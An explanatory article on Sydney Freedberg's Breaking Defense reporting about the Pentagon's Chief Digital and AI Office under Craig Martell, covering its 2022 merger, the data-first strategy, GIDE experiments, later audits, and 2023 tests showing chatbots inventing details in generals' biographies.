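# Sydney J. Freedberg Jr.'s reporting on the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, Craig Martell and generative AI

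## Freedberg, Breaking Defense and the office created in 2022

Sydney J. Freedberg Jr. covers military technology for Breaking Defense, an American defence news site. For years he has reported on the offices through which the Pentagon has tried to bring artificial intelligence into the US armed forces. Since 2022 the main one has been the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, or CDAO (an abbreviation also used for the title of its head). Its first chief was Craig Martell, a computer scientist who came from the ride-hailing company Lyft and held the post for about two years, as generative AI reached the general public.

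Generative AI produces new text, code or images, whereas earlier systems mostly sorted or labelled existing material. A large language model is the kind that works with text. Its developers train it on very large amounts of writing to predict the next piece of a text, and it composes an answer by repeating that prediction. The results sound plausible, but the model cannot check its own facts, according to Fortune's *When Uncle Sam hallucinates* (2024), an opinion article on government use of these tools.

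### Freedberg's career and beat

Freedberg began covering defence at National Journal magazine in 1997 and joined Breaking Defense in 2011. The site launched that year as AOL Defense, and the publisher Breaking Media bought it in 2013, according to Small Wars Journal. He was deputy editor for the first decade and wrote mainly about the US Army, along with strategy and policy. He then became a contributing editor, and the masthead of July 2026 still lists him as "Contributing Editor, Advanced Technologies", covering cyber, robotics and AI.

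Freedberg's title of contributing editor helps explain the pattern of his coverage. The same masthead lists staff reporters for the day-to-day beats. Mark Pomerleau covers networks and information warfare, and Carley Welch, now on the Army beat, previously covered networks and digital warfare. News about the CDAO naturally goes to the reporters on those beats, while a contributing editor is freer to pick a subject and write about it at length.

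Freedberg covered the Pentagon's AI work before the CDAO existed. The CDAO's best-known predecessor was the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, or JAIC, the Pentagon's central AI office from 2018. Freedberg reported that Google and other companies were working with the JAIC despite earlier fights over Project Maven, a military AI programme that had set off protests among Google's staff. He also wrote about the Joint Common Foundation, a standard set of cloud tools for any AI project in the department. Breaking Defense lists that article among its stories about Jack Shanahan, the JAIC's founding director.

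Shanahan's successor, Lieutenant General Michael Groen, gave Freedberg an exclusive interview. Groen argued that the military's huge headquarters were too slow to survive and easy targets for missiles, so AI had to replace their manual processes. According to Breaking Defense's summary of another Freedberg story, Groen complained that many people still expected somebody to deliver "a big box of AI" to their desk. Freedberg kept up these contacts, and his 2023 article on generative AI centred on Shanahan and Groen, who had both retired by then.

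### How four bodies became one office

The JAIC was one of four bodies combined into the CDAO, each with a different job and place in the hierarchy. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) traces the JAIC to a memo of 27 June 2018, which placed it under the department's chief information officer. The JAIC was supposed to turn AI technology into tools that units could use and to coordinate AI projects of more than $15 million a year. It started with large shared problems such as disaster relief and predicting when equipment would need maintenance.

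The Defense Digital Service supplied quick technical solutions across the department and answered to the immediate office of the secretary and deputy secretary. The Chief Data Officer was legally required to provide common, usable data sets for the whole department and reported through the chief information officer, as the JAIC did at first. Advana, a platform for analytics and auditing, came from the Comptroller's office, which handles the Pentagon's finances.

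Under this arrangement, somebody who wanted an AI tool for, say, spare parts needed data from one body, a platform from another and software engineers from a third. The four had begun to cooperate by 2021, according to CDAO's own history. That year the Chief Data Officer and the JAIC started a joint programme to help the combatant commands, the headquarters that run US military operations, and Advana's staff worked with the Chief Data Officer on a data catalogue. But no official below the top of the department was in charge of all four. A senior defence official told reporters in December 2021 that the aim was to integrate data, software and AI in a single "tech stack", meaning layers of infrastructure and software that fit together.

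The merger plan went through several versions. In November 2021 Aaron Mehta, now the site's editor in chief, first reported that the Pentagon planned to put the JAIC, the Defense Digital Service and the Chief Data Officer under one new official, provisionally titled the Chief Data and AI Officer. At that point the three were apparently going to remain separate offices, each with its own leader.

Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks made the plan official in a memo of 8 December 2021, which Andrew Eversden covered for the site. Hicks named the CDAO as successor to the JAIC and had it report directly to the deputy secretary. The Congressional Research Service treats this as a promotion from the chief information officer's organisation to the department's second-highest civilian, and Hicks later said the purpose was an "empowered" CDAO. The memo also placed the CDAO between the Defense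 Digital Service and the secretary's office, which was closer to a demotion for the service.

The new office reached initial operation on 1 February 2022. Hicks issued two further memos that day. One listed the CDAO's functions: leading strategy and policy on data, analytics and AI; removing obstacles to their adoption; building shared digital infrastructure; spreading tools that already worked; and sending technical help in a crisis. The other distinguished the CDAO's role from those of other senior officials involved in AI. That month, a senior official told reporters that the CDAO would take over Advana, which Mehta's original story had not mentioned.

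By May the Pentagon had dropped the idea of keeping separate offices under one umbrella. Breaking Defense's *Say goodbye to JAIC and DDS, as offices cease to exist* reported that the JAIC, the Defense Digital Service and the Advana team would stop being separate offices on 1 June. The Pentagon would keep their staff but spread them through the new organisation. The 960th Cyberspace Wing's *Digital transformation, AI important in keeping battlefield edge, leaders say* confirms that the new organisation became fully operational on 1 June 2022.

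The Chief Data Officer was the exception, because a 2019 law required that official to report through the chief information officer and a memo from Hicks could not override it. The Pentagon instead made the Chief Data Officer "operationally aligned" with the CDAO, inside one of its directorates but with the old reporting line intact. According to an internal memo that Breaking Defense obtained, the CDAO was to draft a legislative proposal to change the rule. This arrangement probably explains why the number of offices the CDAO absorbed is given as three in some articles and four in others.

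The merger was still incomplete in practice after the office reached full operation. In Nextgov's *DOD's new data king is skeptical of AI ‘pixie dust’* (2022), published that December, Martell said the office had spent the previous six months trying to work out how to turn four organisations into one. The merger's main institutional gain, a direct line to the deputy secretary, lasted until August 2025.

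### Craig Martell

Martell had been a tenured professor of computer science at the Naval Postgraduate School, a Navy university, for over a decade. A copy of the official biography, on a page headed *Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office*, says that Martell specialised in natural-language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language, and directed the school's laboratory in that field. Martell then held senior machine-learning posts at LinkedIn, Dropbox and Lyft. The Pentagon's first CDAO was therefore, by training, an expert in the field that produced large language models, which gives some weight to Martell's later warnings about them. For example, Defense Digital Service's *DDS x AI Village for DEF CON 31* records Martell telling the hacker conference DEF CON that a model does not reason like a human just because it speaks like one.

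The Pentagon named Martell in April 2022. Jaspreet Gill, then a reporter at Breaking Defense, interviewed him exclusively on 21 April for *Lyft exec Craig Martell tapped as Pentagon’s AI chief*. Martell had taught officers and studied military AI but had never worked in the Pentagon's bureaucracy, and he admitted to Gill that he did not yet know "what levers to pull". The department had already chosen a deputy who knew the bureaucracy, Margaret Palmieri, the founder of the Navy's Digital Warfare Office.

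Martell thought he could bring a habit from industry of trying something, seeing that it does not work and quickly trying something else. He wanted to find the office's most important customers first and ask what was broken in their people, processes and tools, which he expected to take three to six months. He wanted to avoid building technology "in a vacuum" and hoping that somebody in the military would want it. The office also had to decide how to use the $600 million the Pentagon had requested for it for fiscal 2023.

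The interview is useful because it predates nearly all the argument about generative AI. Martell expected "hard things" and a challenge but didn't specify them. He did say that the office must first find where it could most help the military's missions, and build accordingly. Defense News' *Pentagon's AI ambitions require high-quality data, CDAO's Martell says* (2022) reported that eight months later he had a more definite policy of getting the data right before building models. Hicks had a somewhat different emphasis when she announced the appointment, hoping that the department would develop and field AI faster.

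Radha Plumb took over as CDAO on 9 April 2024, according to CDAO's list of announcements. A few weeks earlier, Congressman Mike Gallagher had asked Martell how people should judge his tenure. Martell answered that he had created a "massive increase in demand for getting it right" (The Washington Times, 2024). This claim is modest, and odd for the head of an office with hundreds of millions of dollars to spend, because it covers what people in the department had come to ask for but not what they had received. It does fit what he told Gill at the beginning. The present chief is Cameron Stanley, who came from Amazon Web Services.

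### Who reported what

Freedberg did not write everything Breaking Defense published on the CDAO. According to the bylines on the site's page of JAIC stories, Mehta and Eversden wrote the 2021 stories on the plan and its announcement, and Gill wrote both the Martell interview and an earlier article on what the new office would do. Gill may well also have written the report on the end of the JAIC in May 2022 and the site's news of Task Force Lima, the generative AI study group that Hicks set up under the CDAO in August 2023. The bylines of those two stories are unconfirmed.

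Four articles from the CDAO's years bear Freedberg's confirmed byline and deal with the office or with the policies and technology around it:

- An article of early 2023 on the Global Information Dominance Experiments (GIDE) V to VIII, a series of exercises that test data sharing and AI for command decisions. The CDAO had just relaunched them with the Joint Chiefs of Staff, as Dietlin (2023), in *DoD Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office Hosts Global Information Dominance Experiments*, announced. Freedberg presented them as an attempt to jolt slow Pentagon processes, and as preparation for JADC2, the plan to link the sensors, commanders and weapons of all the services.
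- An article, also of early 2023, on the revised Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. Freedberg reported that the revision refined the review process and added broad ethical principles, but still did not forbid such weapons.
- A follow-up on the call by 33 countries for a treaty to restrict lethal autonomous weapons, which US officials opposed in favour of non-binding "best practices".
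- The 2023 article on generative AI in which Shanahan and Groen said that its potential was too big to ignore, but that its habit of making things up was for now "a showstopper".

Only the GIDE article is directly about the CDAO's work. Breaking Defense's author page for Freedberg confirms that article and the two on autonomous weapons, and the JAIC page confirms the one on generative AI. These articles and his earlier coverage of the JAIC show that Freedberg was more interested in how the technology would affect military decisions than in who reported to whom.

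A larger group of later articles covers the same subjects, but their authorship is unconfirmed. In Breaking Defense, *How GIDE grows* (2024) returns to the subject of Freedberg's GIDE article as the experiments open up to the Army, allied countries and contractors. *‘Fight tonight’ vs ‘Getting it right’* sets out Martell's case for replacing quick improvised software with systems that last, and *GIDE goes wide* follows the experiments under Plumb. Breaking Defense also published a report on the use of chatbots in the ninth experiment. In a 2025 article, Shanahan criticises the CDAO's loss of its direct line to the deputy secretary. Another from that year, on Breaking Defense's list of stories, covers the CDAO's contracts for commercial "frontier AI", totalling $800 million. Freedberg may have written several of these, given the subjects and the familiar sources, but his colleagues covered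 the same subjects, so subject matter alone is not enough to identify the author.

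## Martell's case for putting data before AI

In September 2022, a little over a hundred days into the job, Martell told an intelligence conference that most of his career had been in AI but that most of his work at the Pentagon probably would not be. He wanted the CDAO to start with data and come to AI last, as Buchaniec (2022) reported for the defence technology site C4ISRNET. Martell kept making this case until he left in 2024. He did not present it as a formal argument, but his speeches and interviews add up to one:

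1. A machine-learning model is only as good as its labelled data, meaning examples that somebody has marked with the correct answer.
2. Companies can build models for the military, but they will not label the military's data.
3. Most people who ask for AI could manage with clean data and a good dashboard.
4. The CDAO should therefore look after the data and the "scaffolding" around models, and leave the models themselves to others.

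In *Clean Data First, Develop AI Later*, an article from the military communications association AFCEA, Martell put labelling and formatting data at 90% of the effort and building the model at 10%. To label data, someone who knows the subject, such as spare parts or missile targeting, has to go through thousands of entries and categorise each one. This estimate applies best to systems that classify things. Developers train large language models mostly on unlabelled text, so an office can start using one without labelling anything. It would still need examples with known answers to measure how often the model is wrong.

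"No vendor is going to label your data for you," Martell told a conference in December 2022, according to Breaking Defense's *No 'magical pixie dust'* (2022). Taken literally, this is too strong, because contractors had labelled drone video for Project Maven, and by February 2024 Martell himself was running a pilot to buy "data labeling as a service". It is more defensible to say that contractors can supply the labour, but the military has the experts who know the right answers and should keep the labelled data. Martell called this data the military's intellectual property and objected to companies that made money by "locking us up".

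Martell also doubted that most people asking for AI needed it. Defense News reported that in the December speech he said they usually wanted a dashboard "that just tells them where their stuff is". By early 2024 he was saying that good data and a dashboard could satisfy 80% of the demand. He cited no count of requests, so the figure is probably an estimate based on his experience as a manager.

The CDAO had first thought its job was to make tools that government staff could use to build models. Martell dropped this idea within months because he expected staff to ask a contractor for a model instead. The scaffolding would help them with labelled data before the purchase and with monitoring once the model was in use. Monitoring matters because a model is trained on past data, and conditions can change. Martell gave the example of a model trained on intact roads, which can go wrong on a cratered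 one. He wanted central control over data but not over AI, since centralising AI would waste the variety of American companies and universities. His successor, Radha Plumb, kept the term "scaffolding". In *AI Transformation at the DOD*, an interview at the Washington think tank CSIS, she described it as computing power, labelled data, testing and risk management.

### An older problem

Freedberg had reported much the same difficulty three years earlier in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon's AI Problem Is 'Dirty' Data* (2019). He interviewed Shanahan, then head of the JAIC, who could not think of any military data that was "really truly AI-ready". Shanahan had learned this on Project Maven, which trained algorithms to spot signs of terrorist activity in drone video. The team had tens of thousands of hours of footage from real missions, but it was on tapes that people had to go and collect. People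 then had to categorise huge numbers of images, and only US nationals with security clearances could do it. The algorithm also had trouble recognising camels from 10,000 feet, possibly because there were too few pictures of them.

Shanahan found civilian image collections too clean, because a model trained on their perfect pictures failed in smoke, haze and cloud. The team also could not train a model on ordinary video and expect it to work in infrared. A model therefore needs correct labels on data that resemble the conditions of use, which is harder to obtain than a tidy database. Shanahan did not think another top-down standard would help. The department already had more than a thousand data standards and did not enforce them all.

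In June 2021 Hicks tried to tackle the problem at the combatant commands. Breaking Defense's *Hicks will send AI data experts to combatant commanders* (2021) described two kinds of team for the 11 commands. "Operational data teams" would stay for some time to catalogue and check the data behind commanders' decisions and automate its delivery. "Flyaway teams" would make shorter visits and apply AI to laborious staff work. Hicks's memo, the Department of Defense's *Accelerating Data and Artificial Intelligence for the Warfighter* (2021), presented the initiative as a way to speed up JADC2. The initiative pursued data and AI work at the same time, whereas Martell later put data first.

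### GIDE V as a worked example

In an early 2023 Breaking Defense article on GIDE V, *With dreams of JADC2, Pentagon relaunches AI-driven command & control experiments*, Freedberg wrote that military command posts were far less advanced than films suggest. Staff officers often had to retype numbers into spreadsheets or copy them onto sticky notes because their networks could not share data directly. They also ignored much potentially useful information for lack of time. General Glen VanHerck, who led the two commands that ran the first GIDE experiments in 2021, told reporters that about 98% of the data from early-warning radars went unanalysed.

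GIDE was supposed to help in three ways, each of which would change something different:

- **Pooling the data** would let a headquarters draw on what all the services knew, using shared cloud servers.
- **Automatic sharing** would end the retyping, and with it the delay and presumably some copying errors.
- **First-pass machine analysis** would search the radar returns, satellite images and social media posts that nobody had time to study. Software might flag transports loading in Chinese ports near Taiwan, for example, and leave people to decide what it meant.

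The retyping strongly supports Martell's argument, because connecting the networks would end it without any AI. The radar data support it less well. People who have no time to look at a dashboard need a model, although the model also needs accessible data. The radar example therefore supports doing the data work first more than it supports the claim that data and a dashboard are usually enough. VanHerck's 98% is also a rough figure for one kind of data, and it doesn't measure how much of the neglected material mattered. Martell himself thought some of the Pentagon's data were useless for decisions.

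Freedberg wrote the article during the week of the exercise, so it gives the exercise's aims but not its results. In the announcement on DVIDS, the military's media service, the exercise commander, Colonel Matthew Strohmeyer, promised a "metrics-based approach" to judging the exercise.

### The 2023 strategy

The data-first argument became department policy in November 2023, with the Department of Defense's *Data, Analytics, and Artificial Intelligence Adoption Strategy* (2023). The document replaced the 2018 AI strategy and the 2020 data strategy, and the CDAO was to lead its implementation. It centres on the "AI Hierarchy of Needs", a pyramid of the same three layers that Martell described to SecurityWeek. Quality data form the base. Analytics and metrics are the middle layer, which helps leaders understand their own field and what affects it. AI is at the top, subject to the department's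 ethical principles.

An appendix defines quality data along seven dimensions:

| Dimension | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | The data match the true values |
| Completeness | The expected information is there |
| Conformity | The data follow agreed standards and procedures |
| Consistency | A value has the same form within and across data sets |
| Uniqueness | Each event has one record |
| Integrity | The origin and history of the data are known |
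| Timeliness | The delay between an event and usable data about it |

The strategy pairs its seven dimensions with an older checklist, VAULTIS, under which data should be visible, accessible, understandable, linked, trustworthy, interoperable and secure. The seven dimensions mostly concern the condition of the data, while VAULTIS mostly concerns whether people can find, combine and safely use it. Both matter because accurate data has little value if nobody can find it, and making inaccurate data easy to access may do harm.

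Quality under this definition depends on the user's needs. An error rate that is tolerable in a rough supply forecast might be unacceptable in targeting. This is sensible, but each part of the department sets its own measures, so the department has no common threshold for when data are good enough for AI.

The strategy also tells owners to treat data as a product with customers. Martell explained how this would work in Breaking Defense's February 2024 report on his "fight tonight" speech. Each database would have a manager whose job rating depended on the database's value to users. Owners would keep their data and publish a description, a contact and a standard interface in a shared catalogue, so that other programs could request the data through the interface. Martell called this arrangement a "data mesh".

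The Defense Innovation Board (2024), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that past data strategies had been hard to apply across the department, as had the "data decrees", rules on data sharing that Hicks issued in May 2021. It blamed unfocused implementation.

### Can troops wait for clean data?

All this takes time, and troops with an urgent problem may not have it. The Pentagon's inspector general had criticised the failure to use Advana to track weapons for Ukraine, but Nextgov pointed out that using the platform was an extra burden for soldiers trying to deliver the weapons quickly. Project Maven is also evidence for moving early. Shanahan admitted to Freedberg that its accuracy was about 50-50 at first, but the team fielded it anyway, collected users' complaints and improved it. If the team had waited for good data, it would have missed the feedback that showed what was wrong.

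Martell said he understood why a large faction in the department wanted to concentrate on the "fight tonight". If only tonight mattered, data quality would not be very important, and the Pentagon could buy a separate system for each problem. But he warned that a sergeant might write a clever program and then move to another post, leaving nobody who knew how to fix it when it broke in the middle of a war. After decades of such fixes, the department had a patchwork of systems that could not exchange data. Martell wanted to impose the fewest rules that would let data flow between the services, so that people close to a problem could still build their own tools.

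The reply is convincing for systems that must eventually work together, as JADC2 requires, but weaker for a tool that one unit needs for a few months. The 2023 strategy offers a compromise in which somebody who asks for an advanced decision model could get a simple dashboard first, and the data would improve through use. On this reading, "data first" means using the simplest tool the data can support, which is much easier to defend than waiting for clean data.

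### What GAO found in 2025

Two years after Freedberg's article, Congress's audit office, GAO, reported in *Defense Command and Control* (2025) that operations centres still relied largely on "swivel chair" work, in which analysts take data from several screens and enter them by hand into another system. GAO was reviewing JADC2, which the Pentagon had renamed CJADC2 to include allies.

By then the CDAO and its partners had held twelve GIDE events and made some progress. US Central Command said that data-sharing methods from one event had increased tenfold the number of targets it could identify and act on in a day. The CDAO also connected two large data systems so that planners, who had been combining documents and slides by hand, could see at once whether supplies would support a proposed operation. This second result is close to what Martell had promised, because the benefit came from joining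 up data. However, both accounts come from officials involved in the work, and GAO found that the organisers had not shared their lessons widely.

The remaining obstacles were mostly outside the CDAO's control. Officials found it hard to loosen secrecy markings, even when sharing was in the US interest. Contractors' proprietary interfaces made systems hard to connect, and the intelligence agencies had their own data rules. Martell had always considered access part of good data, but his office could not change classification policy. CDAO officials also told GAO that the department would have no single data repository or integration layer.

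GAO recommended a framework to guide spending and measure progress, a way to share lessons, and a proper effort to deal with the obstacles. The Pentagon agreed with the last two recommendations and partly agreed with the first.

### The data orders of January 2026

The Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now also calls itself, tried to solve the access problem by ordering its components to share data. In an AI strategy memo of 9 January, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the military departments and other components 30 days to send the CDAO their current data catalogues, listing their data, system interfaces and means of access at every classification level. The CDAO could now direct the release of any department data to cleared users with a valid purpose, within security guidelines. Anyone who refused a CDAO request had seven days to justify the refusal to the under secretary for research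 and engineering, who could take the dispute to the deputy secretary.

The May 2021 memo had already required the catalogues. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon rolls out major reforms of R&D, AI* called the deadlines and the route for appeals "new teeth". But the orders concern access, and don't require anybody to label data or check that the data are correct. Hegseth's wider strategy also favoured speed, and listed testing and certification among the possible "blockers" to remove. Martell, by then chief technology officer at Lockheed Martin, was less enthusiastic that week, saying that AI "sometimes" works with the right data and the right use, as Censer reported for Aerospace America.

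### What became of Advana

Advana's first task, in 2019, was to reconcile incompatible databases for a financial audit, but officials found so many other uses for it that the platform strained under the load. The Department of War's *Transforming Advana to Accelerate Artificial Intelligence and Enhance Auditability* (2026), issued by the deputy secretary's office on the same day as the AI strategy, split the platform into three programmes. The War Data Platform would supply data to AI and other applications across the department, a second programme would support the audit, and a third would sort out the remaining applications. The CDAO and the comptroller had 60 days to review every tool and move or drop those without an important use.

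Andrew Mapes, a senior CDAO official, still made Martell's argument after the split. He said in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that none of the department's AI would succeed unless the department got its own "data house in order".

An audit published on 7 May 2026 showed that the CDAO was far from doing so on its own platform, Advana, which by May 2025 held 65.7 petabytes (65.7 million gigabytes) of data from 437 systems. The Department of War Inspector General's *Audit of Interface Controls Over the DoW's Advancing Analytics Repository* (2026) examined the controls on the 387 systems that were not financial. The CDAO had connected 78 of them without first making a data-sharing agreement. It had no effective checks that incoming data were accurate and complete, and did not automatically tell system owners when a transfer went wrong. CDAO officials blamed staff shortages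 and turnover, and said they had not thought the federal security standard applied to every system.

The auditors found that the CDAO had little way of knowing how much of the data was wrong, although accuracy and completeness come first in its own strategy's definition of quality. They did not measure this themselves. They also found only limited examples of senior leaders routinely using Advana's non-financial data, even though the office's first chief had said that data are valuable only if they have customers. The department agreed to act on two of the inspector general's twelve recommendations, and the other ten were unresolved when the audit came out.

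## Why language models were not trusted with facts

Martell's remedy for most of the Pentagon's AI troubles was better data, but chatbots in 2023 got facts wrong even when the correct data were public. In *Pentagon should experiment with AIs like ChatGPT*, published on 6 April 2023, Freedberg (2023) showed this using Jack Shanahan and Michael Groen, the retired generals who had run the JAIC and whose official biographies were online. He opened the article with a hypothetical ChatGPT, trained on secret intelligence, that could give an analyst a profile of a terrorist within seconds, but he cautioned that nobody could yet count on such a profile being true.

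A plausible statement by a generative AI system that has no basis in fact is usually called a hallucination. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025), a survey of the research, uses a slightly wider definition that includes statements without support from outside evidence, which would cover a guess that happened to be correct.

### Two generals and three chatbots

The test was to ask the chatbots who Shanahan and Groen were and let the two men judge the answers. ChatGPT 3.5 correctly identified Shanahan as a retired Air Force officer and AI expert who had directed Project Maven and the JAIC. It also described him as an Air Force Academy graduate, a fighter pilot and an adviser to the AI company DeepMind, none of which was true. Nearly every date was wrong, some by almost a decade.

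Shanahan called ChatGPT 4's answer "almost as bad". It included different wrong jobs and dates, and two children who did not exist. Google's Bard did somewhat better but still wrongly described him as a pilot and listed assignments he had never had. Asking either version of ChatGPT the same question again produced a new set of errors.

Groen thought ChatGPT 3.5's account of his views on AI was "pretty good". It described him as enthusiastic about military AI but strict about ethics. However, it got his birthplace, his college and the year he joined the military wrong, and made mistakes about the units he had served in or commanded. The article gives no results for Groen from ChatGPT 4 or Bard.

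Freedberg's test is anecdotal and covers only two people, who had held the same job. He did not count the claims or score the answers, so the test does not show an error rate or how much better Bard was. But a scored study from the same period suggests that the errors about the generals were not just chance. Min and colleagues developed FActScore, a method that splits a generated biography into single claims and checks each one. According to *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026), they found support for only 58% of the claims in ChatGPT's biographies.

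### How a plausible answer goes wrong

Micah Musser, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Freedberg that a language model chooses each new word by scoring how likely every possible word is, then picking one of the more likely ones, partly at random. If somebody asks a very specific question and the model has not memorised the answer, it may make one up.

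Dimitry Fisher of the AI company Aicadium added that these models had no memory in the human sense and could not quote their sources. Earlier language systems had separate mechanisms for memorising facts and inferring patterns, but they ran too slowly to be useful. The industry therefore took what Fisher called an "architectural shortcut" and moved to the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT, which encodes only probable correlations between words.

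This helps explain Shanahan's imaginary career. Many Air Force officers went to the Academy and many fly, so words about the Academy and flying are likely to follow the name of an Air Force general. Groen had a similar theory that the model had combined the internet's many Marines called Michael into a credible but mostly wrong biography of him.

The random choice of words explains why the answers changed, but it is not the main reason they were wrong. A model that always chose the most likely word would give the same answer every time, and that answer might still be that Shanahan attended the Academy. A changing answer is therefore a useful warning sign, but an answer can be wrong even if it never changes.

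Shanahan said that the system "does not know facts". This is true in the sense that a language model has no database inside, but it does contain factual information. ChatGPT got Shanahan's best-known jobs right, for example. A fact that appears in thousands of articles presumably leaves a stronger correlation than a general's graduation date. ChatGPT presents both in equally confident prose, so a reader can't tell from the tone which is more reliable.

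Errors also add up over a biography. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose that a biography has five details, each right with probability 0.8 and independent of the others. The probability that all five are right is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33

If errors were independent, a system that gets four details in five right would produce a fully correct five-detail biography only about 33% of the time. Real errors are probably not independent, because once a system has written that someone is an Academy graduate, it is more likely to add "fighter pilot". At the same average accuracy, fully correct biographies would then be somewhat more common, but the faulty ones would contain more errors.

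### What Shanahan and Groen wanted to do

Both generals wanted the Pentagon to start experimenting soon, cautiously and with careful training, but to use the systems seriously only if somebody could fix the hallucinations. They disagreed about what to emphasise in the meantime.

Shanahan called hallucination "a showstopper for intelligence", but in the short term he was more worried about how little action he saw in the government. He wanted to give users the tools now, with limits on their use, and then concentrate on education, training and feedback. He thought it sensible to begin with personnel, budgeting and logistics. In the longer term, he thought the military had to use generative AI across the whole intelligence cycle.

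Project Maven had improved through roughly this kind of user feedback, but a language model's mistakes can be harder to spot. A Maven user could look at the video and see that the software had mislabelled something, whereas an invented date looks just like a real one. Feedback only helps if users notice the mistakes, which is a good reason to start with office work that somebody will check anyway.

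Groen thought practical use of generative AI was still years away and did not want the Pentagon at "the cutting edge" of it. He wanted to build narrow AI first, meaning systems that each do one job, such as tracking inventories, planning distribution or identifying threats. He said this was like "office automation, not like killer robots". The Pentagon could add generative AI on top of these systems once the technology was ready. The narrow systems would be useful even if nobody ever solved hallucination, and building them would improve the data, which was also Martell's priority.

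Groen was nevertheless more enthusiastic than Shanahan about the long run. People without technical training could question a chatbot in ordinary English, and it could connect subjects that specialised systems keep apart. The weakness of his plan is that an organisation learns little about a tool it hardly uses. His position is compatible with Shanahan's, since a small trial in a budget office does not stop anyone from building an inventory system. They would conflict mainly over money and skilled staff.

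Fisher expected a fix to take "probably a few years". Shanahan thought the flaws were so serious that the big companies would spend heavily on fixing them, but did not know how well that would work.

### Three worries in "scared to death"

Less than a month later Martell gave the most quoted of his opinions on the subject. At TechNet Cyber, a conference in Baltimore, on 3 May 2023 he said that he was "scared to death" of generative AI's potential to deceive, according to Global Government Forum's *Agencies ‘don’t have the tools’ to head off ChatGPT threat* (2023). The fuller account in Breaking Defense, whose author is unconfirmed, shows that he had three different things in mind:

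- A model can produce false statements.
- People may believe them, because the model "speaks fluently and authoritatively".
- Adversaries can use the same fluency to deceive people deliberately, which makes it "a perfect tool for disinformation".

Freedberg's article was mostly about false statements. Martell's "biggest fear" concerned fluency and disinformation, and he explicitly distinguished the risk of using ChatGPT from the risk of adversaries using it.

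False statements, misplaced trust and disinformation need different remedies. Better models would reduce false statements. Users who trust too easily need ways of checking, and AFCEA's *Quality Data and Validation Are Critical for AI* reported Martell's view that anyone who did not validate the output was "being irresponsible". He said people should use ChatGPT only for fun unless they were willing to follow up the sources. Against disinformation, he wanted tools that detect machine-written text, and he told the companies in the room, "don't just sell us the generation."

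Making models more accurate could even worsen the other two problems. A model that makes fewer mistakes is no less useful to a propagandist, and users who rarely see errors may stop looking for them.

Other officials at the conference were less alarmed. Lieutenant General Robert Skinner, head of the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs much of the military's computer network, had opened his speech the day before with an AI clone of his voice. He told reporters that he was not scared of generative AI, though using it well would be a challenge. His chief technology officer, Stephen Wallace, suggested using it for office work, drafting contracts and labelling data. Martell disagreed about labelling, saying in Defense One's *The Pentagon’s AI Chief Is ‘Scared to Death’ of ChatGPT* (2023) that AI tools for it "just don't work".

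### Acceptability conditions

At the hacker conference DEF CON on 11 August 2023, Martell proposed "acceptability conditions", meaning a stated level of performance that a model must reach before anybody uses it for a given task. They would come with measurements of how accurate the model is and how often it hallucinates, according to the technology site VentureBeat. Martell asked the hackers to find out how the models break, because without that knowledge nobody could set the conditions or push companies to meet them. The Decoder's *Top Pentagon official warns against use of generative AI in military* reported that he compared the conditions to the standards for self-driving cars and also wanted reliable ways to validate output automatically.

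His main reason was the effort of checking a model's output, such as finding the hallucinations in 30 paragraphs of text. People often turn to a language model because they are not experts in the subject, which also makes them less able to correct its mistakes.

Martell wanted "five nines", or 99.999% correct answers, for a soldier in the field who asks how to set up new equipment. He imagined a model telling the soldier to connect two parts, which then blow up. The figure allows one error in 100,000 answers and would be very hard to verify. To be 95% confident that a model was that reliable, testers would need it to answer about 300,000 representative questions with known answers and get every one right. It is unclear whether a human instructor or a printed manual would pass. "Five nines" is probably best read as a claim that some uses need near-perfect accuracy, rather than as a worked-out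 test standard.

In SecurityWeek's *Insider Q&A* later that year, Martell said that commercial language models were "definitely not constrained to tell the truth", but suggested that some uses might be low-risk, such as writing first drafts, which a person will edit, and generating code, which a programmer will compile. Models might also help people find information, provided that somebody could confirm the facts. He called these hypothetical examples, not policy, because Task Force Lima was still studying the possible uses.

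He explained the idea with his own car. He trusted its adaptive cruise control but thought its lane-keeping was terrible, so he used only the cruise control. Asking whether he trusted "the car's AI" would have made little sense. Whether to trust a language model depends on how much harm an error would do and how hard the error is to catch.

In March 2024, shortly before he left, Martell applied the same reasoning to Congress's hopes and fears about AI. AI is "neither a panacea, nor is it a Pandora's box", he told a House Armed Services subcommittee (*The Technology and AI Fight for 21st-Century Operations*, 2025). It would not solve every American problem, nor would every fear come true if an adversary had it. He was frustrated with companies that sold AI as magic, because when he asked about particular uses, they could name only a small set that they knew how to measure.

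He also told the subcommittee that generative AI was most useful for helping experts do their jobs better and dangerous as a way for novices to replace them. Representative Matt Gaetz objected that he had seen many novices perform like experts with these tools. Gaetz also used the chatbots Claude and ChatGPT to check each other. Martell had no objection as long as the output was easy to check. A second model can catch some errors, but two models that have learned the same pattern may both wrongly say that Shanahan attended the Academy. Martell said that whether hallucination would ever disappear was an open experimental question.

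Judging each use separately also takes a lot of work, which is a more serious difficulty. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, point out that generative models do many tasks and change constantly, whereas the Pentagon's older AI systems did one task and stayed fixed. A test result can therefore go out of date when the company updates the model. This adds to the work Martell's approach requires, though it is also a reason to keep testing.

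### Factual accuracy in 2025 and 2026

The chatbots Freedberg tested are now outdated. Current systems can search the web and cite what they find, so they can look up Shanahan's official biography, as he wanted. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) states that ChatGPT had web browsing on by default by August 2025 and also reports a test on biographies of notable people.

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics that penalises wrong answers but not refusals to answer. Artificial Analysis, the company behind the test, ranks newer models in *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026). *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) counted how often models named software packages that do not exist when writing code.

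| Measured by | Model | Task | Web search | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | gpt-5-thinking | Biographies of notable people | Off | 3.7% of claims wrong |
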